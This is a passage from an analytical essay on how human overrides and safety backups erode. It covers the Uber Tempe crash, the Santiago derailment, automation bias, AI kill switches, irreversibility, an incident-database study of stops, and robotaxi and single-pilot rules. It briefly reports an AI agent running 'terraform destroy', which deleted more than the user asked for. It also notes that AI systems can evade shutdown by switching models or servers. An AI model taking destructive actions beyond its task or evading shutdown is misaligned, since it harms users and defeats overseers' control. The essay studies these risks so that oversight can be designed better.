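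Uber said it introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded over the previous 18 months. However, the records do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

The delay was not the only thing that weakened the brakes. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and did not let it build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5), which was longer than the 1.2 seconds left when the system recognised the emergency. A rough calculation shows how much each restriction mattered:

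| Braking from 1.2 seconds before the original impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, same limit on build-up | 30 to 35 mph |
| No delay, and the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash | 20 to 25 mph |

The calculation leaves out any lag in the brakes and the extra time for the pedestrian to move out of the way. It suggests that removing the delay alone would have helped only moderately. Allowing braking to build up four times as fast, as Uber later did, would have made more difference.

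The missing alert probably mattered less than it might seem. An alert at the start of the delay would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator looked up about 1 second before impact anyway. Volvo's warning would have given her 2.5 seconds.

After the crash, Uber phased out the delay and allowed the system to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this does not show that the system could have worked without the delay at 45 mph.

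### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. About five months before the crash, Uber gave the recording task to the driver. It said that a new tablet had made the task simpler, and that using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars.

Uber had reason to doubt that one operator would be enough. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. They dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The operator in the Tempe crash spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

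The second operator's official job was to collect data, but from the seat next to the driver they could also notice a hazard or see that the driver had stopped watching the road. A manager who compared the tablet with the laptop would see that the tablet could record the data, but would not see that it couldn't watch the road or the driver. The NTSB found that removing the second operator gave the remaining operator more to do and removed another layer of redundancy.

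It is less certain that a second operator would have prevented the crash, because nobody can simulate a person's behaviour the way Volvo simulated its brakes. But an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to respond, according to the NTSB. A second operator would also have had more than half an hour to object to the driver watching a television programme.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. People who monitor a reliable machine tend to lose attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately accounted for this.

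Uber's separate decisions also depended on one another. The driving system could hold off braking because the operator was there to act. Uber could switch off Volvo's automatic braking because it had its own system and an operator. It then reduced the number of operators. The departments at the invented chemical plant dropped their protections in the same way. Uber had no safety division to assess the combined effect of its decisions. Its head of operations, whose department ran the tests, also had the duties of safety manager.

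When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also moved safety and training staff out of the operations department. With these protections in place, Uber did much less testing than before, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

### The train at Santiago de Compostela

On 24 July 2013, a passenger train from Madrid to Ferrol entered a curve outside Santiago de Compostela, in north-western Spain, at about 179 km/h. The limit was 80 km/h. The train derailed and about 80 people died. The driver had been talking on the phone with a colleague on the train and had lost track of where he was.

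Much of the line had the European Train Control System, which brakes a train that exceeds the permitted speed if the driver does not. It needs equipment both beside the track and on the train. In 2012, the train operator Renfe switched off the on-board equipment on this type of train, with the agreement of Adif, the company that manages the track. The stated reason was that faults in the equipment were causing delays. The trains still had an older Spanish system, which could stop a train that passed a red signal but was not set up to slow trains for this curve.

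Punctuality therefore took priority over an automatic backup, much as the theory of erosion would predict. But the backup may not have covered the curve. The European system's trackside equipment ended about four kilometres before it, so even a train with everything switched on would have entered the curve without the system enforcing the 80 km/h limit.

Critics of the switch-off reply that the system would still have helped, because it alerts the driver and asks for an acknowledgement when a train leaves the equipped section. At 200 km/h, the train would have taken 72 seconds to cover the remaining four kilometres, enough time to brake if the alert had reminded the driver where he was. The alert might have done so, but a driver can acknowledge a routine message without thinking, especially during a phone call.

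Ending the trackside equipment before the curve may therefore have mattered more than switching off the equipment on the train. A simpler protection was also available. After the accident, Adif installed beacons on the approach to the curve that made the older system brake speeding trains. The dispute over criminal responsibility was still before the Spanish courts more than twelve years after the derailment, and an appeal judgment was reported in January 2026.

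The driver had full control of the train and could have braked at any time. The European system, which he lacked, would have braked the train when he failed to, so it was a machine override rather than a human one.

### How well the cases fit

Uber's removal of the second operator fits the idea of erosion best. The company made the change for operational reasons, because it wanted more cars on the road. This also removed a protection that the second operator had provided, though it was nobody's official task. The main uncertainty is whether a second operator would have prevented the crash.

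The other changes in Tempe only partly fit the pattern of erosion. Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking because the two companies' systems interfered with each other, and it delayed its own system's braking because of false alarms. Both reasons were about how the car worked rather than cost. But Uber did not adequately assess what it was giving up, so the loss of Volvo's braking resembles erosion even though it was deliberate.

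At Santiago, Renfe and Adif gave up a safety function to reduce delays, which fits the pattern well. But the link to the deaths is weak because the function did not cover the curve where the train derailed.

Only in the 737 MAX case did people lose ways of overruling a machine. The evidence for cost pressure in that case is strongest on why pilots did not know about MCAS, which the wish to avoid simulator training helps to explain. The control column, however, stopped working against MCAS for a technical reason, and Boeing defended the new switches by pointing to its existing procedure. In Tempe and at Santiago, the operator and the driver kept their own controls, and the weakened protections were mainly there to catch mistakes by a person or by the automation. These accidents therefore support the claim that companies weaken backups more than the claim that they remove human overrides.

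## Can an override be lost while the button still works?

The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe had working brakes but was not watching the road. An intact override can become less usable because the system works well. People who rarely have to step in lose practice and stop watching. A company that relies on the system finds it harder to do without it, and a faster system passes on more of its work before anyone can stop it.

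### Out of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London, explains how operators lose the ability to take over. It deals mainly with chemical plants and similar works. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge gives five reasons why people do this badly:

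1. Physical skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched a screen for years may be a novice again.
2. Knowledge fades too, and people learn how a plant behaves mainly by running it. The first supervisors of an automated plant had often run it by hand, but their successors never did.
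3. A person who is not running the process has no detailed picture of its present state. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.
4. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed.
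5. Nobody can check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them. And if its owners installed it because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a doubtful guide to whether its decisions are acceptable.

Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have less. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault by correcting for it until it no longer could, as autopilots did when they held aircraft steady against uneven icing.

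Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely step in. A manager looking for savings will find that hard to accept, but operators may see the problem sooner. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

A later study supports part of her argument. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to the automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising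 a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect among doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

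That is a fall of about a fifth, but the patients were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they had got used to waiting for the software to point things out.

Automation can also help people in an emergency. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning more when something went wrong with the aircraft, perhaps because they did not also have to fly it.

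### Why people trust a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automatic system despite evidence that it is wrong. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, one user describes asking an AI agent to delete some duplicate cloud resources. The user had just given the agent an archive of older records when it said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in a particular set of records. The agent said this would be cleaner and simpler, which "looked logical" to the user, who let the command run.

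Some deference to a good machine is reasonable. Suppose an operator doubts 90 per cent of a system's wrong decisions and 2 per cent of its right ones. If 1 decision in 100 is wrong, about 31 per cent of her doubts are justified. If engineers improve the system until only 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, the figure falls to about 4 per cent. Her judgement is as good as before, but her doubts are now so often false alarms that she learns from experience to ignore them.

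Her deference becomes a bias when she gives a doubt less weight than even these odds justify, or stops looking for errors. *The Law of Stop* notes the opposite error, in which "algorithm aversion" leads some supervisors to overrule a machine that is right.

### What it costs to stop

Whether a 4 per cent doubt justifies stopping a system depends on the cost of stopping. Suppose a factory's control software may have developed a fault, and checking it means switching it off for a day. If the software is faulty and keeps running, the damage will cost as much as five days' output.

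If the staff can run the factory by hand at 80 per cent of normal output, switching off the software loses 20 per cent of a day's output. Switching it off is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 4 per cent (0.2 ÷ 5). If they can manage only 10 per cent by hand, switching it off loses 90 per cent of a day's output, and the probability has to be above 18 per cent (0.9 ÷ 5).

With the improved system, the operator's doubts are right slightly more than 4 per cent of the time. One doubt is just enough to justify stopping the software in the factory that can run by hand, but in the other factory she should wait for more evidence. A second, independent warning of the same quality would raise the probability of a fault to about 67 per cent, which is more than enough to justify stopping the software there too. But the software keeps running while she waits. The example treats the damage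 as fixed, and if it grew during that time, waiting would be less attractive.

Companies can lose the ability to work by hand without anyone changing the stop button. If the software hardly ever stops, it is easy to cut the staff who could run the lines manually and the stock that would cover a day's interruption. These cuts make stopping more expensive, but that becomes apparent only when someone needs to stop. The loss counts as erosion if nobody considered the added expense when making the cuts.

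This problem came up repeatedly in 2026, when members of the US Congress proposed requiring "kill switches" that could quickly shut down AI systems. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University, note that a shutdown could affect a single chip or an entire data centre, and that broader shutdowns may cause more disruption. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive measure that would end the incident. This is sensible but takes time, because someone has to find out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it, who controls that measure and how to reach them.

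Two security executives quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* expect a shutdown to hurt businesses. Gary Barlet of Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt work overnight, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller firms are at greater risk because they probably depend on the same few models. Both work for companies that sell security products, and neither gives a figure for the damage.

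In the one real case so far, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that British users lost access without warning. Anthropic had fully restored access by 1 July. But this was a mild test of dependence, because one model had been on general release for only three days and the other had gone only to a small group of organisations. Businesses would find it harder to lose a model they had used for two years and reorganised their staff around.

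Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, extend the concern to power grids, transport and communications. They expect AI to gradually replace human workers there, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They want safeguards now, before changing direction becomes too expensive. This is a forecast, but it follows the same logic as the factory, except that a water company's customers cannot wait a day for water.

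### Work already passed on

Stopping a program does not undo what it has already set in motion. At the port terminal, a supervisor who switched off the routing program would not thereby stop the vehicles it had already sent out. *The Law of Stop* lists six places at which someone could interrupt an AI agent, and finds that an interruption at any one of them is only partial. Four of them show why:

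| What someone stops | What may continue |
|---|---|
| The AI model | Instructions it has already issued |
| The agent's access to one tool | The agent's program, which may try again or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | Nothing there, but the program can start again on another server |
| The electricity | Effects outside the machine, such as payments already made |

Different organisations often control these places. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen adds that the program around a model can switch to a competitor's model if it loses its connection. He says such a program is only 20 to 30 lines of code, and it can run almost anywhere.

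Cutting the power is not a sure way to stop an AI system. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator's control. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Backup power is a safety feature designed to do this, but here it would get in the way of an emergency shutdown.

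Making a system more efficient can reduce how much a person can undo after stopping it, even if the stop button works exactly as before. Suppose a program sends 10 payments a minute, and the bank holds each one for two hours before it becomes final. A supervisor who notices an error after 30 minutes can stop the program and recall all 300 payments. The company then switches to a faster service that makes payments final after 5 minutes. Customers get their money sooner, but if the supervisor notices the next error after 30 minutes, she can recall only the last 50 payments because the other 250 are already final.

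For this reason, *The Law of Stop* proposes that the law require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a transfer or keeping deleted files recoverable. The requirement would apply only to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

### How often does something stop a harmful AI system?

Oren Perez, the law professor who wrote *The Law of Stop*, also examined what happened in past incidents. He started from 1,480 reports in the AI Incident Database and set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 independently. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand, which included judging some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213:

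| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but the legal authority was missing | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent, though a stop was available in 340 of them. Perez counted a stop as available if someone could have activated it, whether by pressing a switch or by using a legal power. This definition does not require that the person had enough information or practice to act in time, so some of the 340 incidents may have had no usable stop.

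Available and missing stops were also hard to tell apart. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to, a coder could reasonably choose either category. The two models' codes differed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule decided the category, Perez counted the stop as available.

The word "stop" covers more than overrides. Uber's suspension of its testing after the Tempe crash counts as a stop, although the crash had already killed a pedestrian. Only 32 of the 241 stops were automatic or built-in cut-offs that worked in real time, and those 32 make up under 3 per cent of all incidents.

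Perez's main claim is that where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal (506 of 632 incidents, or 80 per cent). This share depends heavily on a coding rule that automatically counted incidents involving AI-generated content spread through online platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, on the ground that the main thing missing for victims was a duty on someone to take the content down. The rule appears in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 cases. If all of those counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall to 41 per cent, but that is an extreme assumption because many would probably count as legal without the rule. Perez's own test reclassified only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, which lowered the share to 68 per cent.

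Perez acknowledges that the claim does not hold for vehicles and machines. The missing element was legal in only 20 per cent of cases where the harm was physical, and in 14 per cent of cases involving agentic systems, a category that includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. In most cases, the technology to stop these systems in time did not exist.

The classifications are uncertain. The models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez then resolved their differences. He also rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five.

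The database cannot show how often overrides work, because incidents that someone stopped before they did any harm are less likely to be reported. The missing stops are not evidence of erosion either, since most of these systems may never have had one. But the results are relevant to the fear that machines will resist being switched off, because missing and unused stops were far more common than resistance in the reports up to May 2026. Perez found only two cases of resistance: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

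### What makes an override usable

A person needs at least five things to use an override:

- Information. The person must be able to see that something is wrong. Bainbridge wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Where people must check a computer's individual decisions, she wants it to work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.
- Time. The warning must come early enough for the person to act. If a failure can do its damage within seconds, Bainbridge thinks only an automatic response will do. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant.
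- Skill. The person must have practised recently, which for a rare emergency means drills or a simulator.
- Authority. Everyone involved must know who may stop the system. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the case of AI built into business software, where either the vendor or the customer's head of IT might be the one to decide.
- An affordable fallback. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing.

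A weakness in any one of these can make the others ineffective. If each were in place 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest, all five would be in place only 59 per cent of the time.

Even when an override works, someone has to use it. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, other passengers walked past on the adjacent staircase. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee came. He died ten days later. Anyone was allowed to press the button, it took no skill, and the passengers had nothing to lose by stopping the escalator. They may not have noticed the button, or may have thought it was for staff.

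## When is it right to remove or limit an override?

The passengers near Boston did not press a stop button when they should have, but people also press them needlessly. In February 2020, a man stopped a train in Fukuoka, Japan, by pressing the emergency button because another passenger was coughing without a mask, according to *Man pushes emergency stop on train after someone coughed* (2020). A needless stop usually only makes people late, but stopping in the wrong place can endanger everyone on board.

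### Why a burning train should not always stop

At about 1:10 am on 6 November 1972, passengers on a night train from Osaka to Aomori reported a fire in the dining car. The train was inside the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 kilometres long. The railway's manual required crews to make an emergency stop if there was a fire, regardless of the tunnel's length, and the train stopped three minutes later.

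The crew could not put the fire out, so they began to uncouple the burning car. At 1:52 a power failure left the train dark and unable to move, with about 760 passengers in a tunnel filling with smoke. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning. Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* lists the stopping rule as one of several causes, along with flammable carriages, poor ventilation and radios that did not work underground.

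Three years earlier, a fire had broken out on another night express in the same tunnel. That driver kept going, firefighters put the fire out in the open, and nobody was hurt. The two fires may have differed in severity, so the comparison doesn't prove that driving on would have saved everyone in 1972. But the 1972 train had less than nine kilometres to go, about nine minutes at 60 km/h, and the last survivors came out almost 13 hours after it stopped.

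The railway then changed its manual to require drivers to take a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping. The same reasoning applies to passengers' emergency controls. A passenger may be the first to see smoke, but the driver knows whether the train is in a tunnel. On Japanese trains, pressing the emergency button alerts the staff, who decide what to do, according to Japan Experience's *What to Do in an Emergency on a Train in Japan*. Under European rail rules, the train brakes by itself if the driver doesn't acknowledge a passenger's alarm within about ten seconds. An alert driver can therefore carry on to a safer place, and the train still stops if the driver has collapsed. If a passenger sets off the alarm while the train is leaving a platform, it brakes immediately, because someone may be caught in a door.

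These designs limit the passenger's override without removing it. Some trains also give passengers a direct control. On trains run by JR East, a Japanese railway company, passengers can open the doors by hand using an emergency handle near the doors of each car. Using the handle brings the train to an emergency stop.

The newer rules have limits too, since a driver can drive out of a tunnel only if the train can still move. In 2011, a train in Hokkaido made an emergency stop in a tunnel that filled with smoke. The manual required staff to confirm a fire by sight before evacuating passengers. Nobody could see the fire, so the staff did not immediately evacuate the 240 passengers, and 40 of them went to hospital, as Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports.

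### Counting the good and bad stops

Suppose people use an override 1,000 times. 50 of those uses prevent 100 units of harm each, and the other 950 cause delays that do 2 units of harm each. The override is worth keeping. If better automation reduces the useful occasions to 5, but people use the override just as often, the override does more harm than good.

| For every 1,000 uses | Original automation | Better automation |
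|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | 5 × 100 = 500 |
| Cost of needless uses | 950 × 2 = 1,900 | 995 × 2 = 1,990 |
| Balance | +3,100 | −1,490 |

With these values, the override is worth keeping if at least 20 uses in 1,000 are justified. Redesigning the override instead of removing it can also improve the balance. Suppose a passenger's button calls the driver instead of stopping the train, which reduces the harm from a needless use from 2 to 0.2. The total harm from the 995 needless uses is then 199, and the button is worth keeping as long as the driver acts on at least two of the five genuine alarms.

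In some tasks, a person cannot help, however good their judgement is. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in a second and may leave the road before the driver reacts to a skid. Stability control can brake individual wheels much sooner. Pilots cannot fly some fast jets without a computer, so a switch to complete manual control would be dangerous.

However, the averages in the table can be misleading because they come from past uses. Better automation removes the common failures first, and the record may not include a rare fault that affects every vehicle at once, such as a faulty software update. Suppose such a fault has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in the time it takes people to use the override 1,000 times. The fault would cause 200,000 units of harm, which the override would prevent. This adds 2,000 units to the override's expected benefit and changes the balance from −1,490 to +510.

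A company that reviewed 10,000 uses would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no fault of this kind (0.99 to the tenth power). To be 95 per cent confident that the fault was too rare to justify keeping the override, it would need about 400,000 uses without the fault. Engineers would probably have changed the software several times by then, and each change could introduce a new fault.

### The case for all or nothing

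The ergonomics paper *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) argues that either a person or a machine should control a task, because sharing control causes problems. It builds on Bainbridge's point that people who rarely have to step in become worse at it. Automation also works best in easy conditions and hands control back to people in difficult ones, when they could most use help. Gradual improvement therefore leads through a dangerous stage, in which the machine is good enough for people to rely on but still needs them as a backup.

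They conclude that designers should wait until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, then introduce it in one step. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle because a graph of human involvement would stay level and then drop suddenly. They make an exception for small parts of a task that need little conscious thought or exceed human abilities, such as stability control.

Young and Stanton expect full automation of driving to take several decades. In the meantime, designers can use the same technology to inform people. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. Young and Stanton suggest using its sensors to warn drivers when they are too close, while the drivers stay in control.

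A serious objection to waiting is that more people die in the meantime. Young and Stanton acknowledge models in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that these estimates may not account for the problems people have when supervising automation. This is a reasonable answer for cars that need a driver on standby, but it doesn't apply to a robotaxi that never hands control to anyone.

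Their argument also doesn't need automation to be perfectly reliable. Suppose attentive drivers mishandle 2 in every 100 dangerous situations. A partly automatic car handles 95 of the 100 correctly and leaves the other 5 to a driver who has stopped paying close attention. If she mishandles 3 of those 5, sharing control is worse than driving by hand, but if she mishandles only 1, it is better. A fully automatic car that mishandled 1 in 100 would also be better than an attentive driver. The case against partial automation therefore depends on how much worse people become at taking over, which researchers can measure for each task.

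### Cars without a steering wheel or pedals

A robotaxi with no manual controls avoids sharing the driving between a person and the system. US rules for such cars were still unsettled in late 2026. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks them afterwards. The federal braking standard requires a foot control for the main brakes.

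In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will ever drive. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* argues that such cars do not need equipment for a human driver. They would still have to stop within the same distance. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that a passenger could press a pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the automated system. The existing rules also discourage new designs. According to Transport Topics, General Motors stopped developing its Origin vehicle in 2024 partly because of uncertainty about the rules on manual controls.

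The stopping-distance test covers only part of what a driver does with a brake pedal, because the driver also decides when to brake. For a driverless car, the measurement would begin when the automated system sends the braking command, so the test would not measure whether the system can recognise a danger and respond to it. Uber's test car in Tempe had working brakes, but its software suppressed braking. NHTSA acknowledges the difference between stopping and deciding to stop, and is developing separate standards for how automated vehicles perform in real driving. If the braking rule takes effect first, carmakers could remove the pedal before there is a federal test of how well the automated system decides when to brake.

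NHTSA also withdrew a proposed voluntary programme in which independent assessors would have examined automated vehicles. The agency expected few companies to take part, and industry groups had objected to the reporting burden. The National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be compulsory.

Zoox and Tesla have meanwhile taken different legal routes. Zoox, which Amazon owns, applied for an exemption from eight federal standards, arguing that its robotaxi is at least as safe overall as a vehicle that meets them. NHTSA granted the exemption in 2026. Tesla certified that its two-seat Cybercab meets every applicable standard, and began charging for rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day.

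Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that NHTSA later ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. Among other things, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had certified the car with temporary controls attached and then removed them. Tesla replied on 30 October and asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. At that point, NHTSA had not found that the car broke any standard. Primary Ignition thinks the new braking rule is unlikely to take effect before 2028, so the old one still applies.

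The Cybercab's safety record is too short to settle the matter. About 573 were on the road in Austin by late November, with no major incidents in more than two months, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). If all of these had driven 100 miles a day for 75 days, they would have covered about 4.3 million miles. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average human drivers would also very likely cover that distance without a death. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the Cybercab's rate is lower would take about 250 million miles with no deaths. The Cybercab also doesn't drive late at night, so a fair comparison would leave out human drivers' late-night crashes.

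Waymo, a rival company, has much stronger evidence. In its published comparisons, which cover tens of millions of driverless miles, its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This supports the claim that a good automated system can do without a driver. It does not show that Tesla's or Zoox's system is equally good, and the Waymo cars in those comparisons still had steering wheels and pedals that staff could use to move them.

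Tesla's guide for emergency services describes a substitute that lets emergency workers move a Cybercab with its touchscreen after identifying themselves to a camera on the side of the car. That may be enough when the car is blocking a fire engine, but it would be less useful after a crash that damaged the screen or the camera.

### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots. The sleeping pilot would remain a backup, but someone would have to wake them first. A more distant proposal is to have only one pilot for the whole flight.

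The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether these arrangements could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. Researchers used an Airbus A320 simulator to study boredom, fatigue and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), and an A350 simulator to test how crews handled normal flight and equipment failures while one pilot rested.

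European guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes during a flight, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The new rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia (grogginess after waking) on how well crews dealt with an interrupted rest, but it had few participants, and earlier research suggests allowing for up to 35 minutes of sleep inertia. Crews also struggled to work as a team again because the resting pilot had missed so much of the flight.

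In the A350 experiment, most participants found it hard to keep to the recovery period. Several called a fixed period unrealistic, especially if the captain had been asleep, in which case the procedure relied on the captain waking up to an emergency and not taking part in it.

EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently show that flying current cockpits with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying them with two. It did not conclude that flying with one is unsafe. It identified five areas of concern: detecting that a pilot has become incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as using the toilet. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well those systems would work.

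EASA plans to have new cockpit technology tested on flights with two pilots before it considers reducing the crew. It does not expect single-pilot airline flights in the next decade, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further, arguing that automation cannot replace a pilot without compromising safety. IFALPA's members and aircraft manufacturers both have a financial interest in the outcome, because it affects pilots' jobs and aircraft sales.

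Evidence from smaller aircraft is suggestive but weak. In September 2026, the FAA ended exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citation jets that normally require two. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reports that these jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as similar models approved for one pilot. The FAA counted aircraft rather than hours, so if the exempted jets flew twice as much, their accident rate per hour would be about the same. The FAA also found falsified records and improper checks of pilots, so it is hard to separate the effect of flying alone from that of poor training.

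### A test for removing an override

A justified removal differs from erosion if it meets four conditions:

1. **An explicit decision.** Someone must identify the override and the harm it prevents, and decide that the platform no longer needs it in that form. Uber's removal of the second operator fails here, because the company considered the work of recording data and overlooked the extra pair of eyes.
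2. **Evidence about failures.** Good results on ordinary days are not enough. The evidence should show what happens when the automation fails, including when every vehicle has the same fault. EASA's study looked for this evidence and did not find enough.
3. **A replacement of equal effect.** The new protection must cover the same dangers at least as well, and must not fail for the same reason as the automation. A touchscreen that stops working whenever the car's computer fails cannot replace a steering wheel in that situation. If the override never reduced the risk, nothing needs to replace it.
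4. **A reviewer who does not gain from the saving.** Tesla saves money by leaving out the controls and also certifies that the car is legal without them, so the independent check depends on NHTSA's audit. While Tesla's answers remain confidential, other experts cannot check its reasoning either.

The Japanese railway's new fire rule meets the first three conditions. The railway changed the rule deliberately after people had died. Instead of stopping immediately, a burning train must now drive into the open air, supported by rescue vehicles and better equipment in long tunnels. The railway was judging its own rule, but the changes cost it money, so it had little reason to exaggerate their benefits.

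If a car without pedals would prevent deaths, a strict review means that people die while the regulator waits for proof. NHTSA's exemption for Zoox is a compromise that allows the company to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year on the road while evidence accumulates. The cap also limits how many cars a common fault could affect. But at 100 miles a day each, 2,500 cars would still need almost three years to cover 250 million miles.

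## How can a safety function be kept out of the optimiser's reach?

When there is no good reason to remove an override or a backup, people have to protect it from continuing pressure to save time and money. Engineers usually do this with a safety function that the optimiser can neither change nor trade against its objective. At the port terminal, for example, the owner could give the supervisor a separate radio link to the brakes of every vehicle on every route. The routing program would still record stops as delays, but the supervisor could stop any vehicle, whichever route the program chose.

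### A separate shutdown system

Chemical plants and refineries have long used separate systems for production and safety. The control system runs production by adjusting valves and pumps to hold temperatures and pressures where the plant works best. The safety system acts only if a measurement passes a set limit, when it shuts the process down. An alarm usually sounds first so that operators can try to correct the problem without losing production.

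IEC 61511 is the international standard for these shutdown systems in process plants. A shutdown system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves. The standard prohibits the system from depending on a device whose failure could cause the emergency, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

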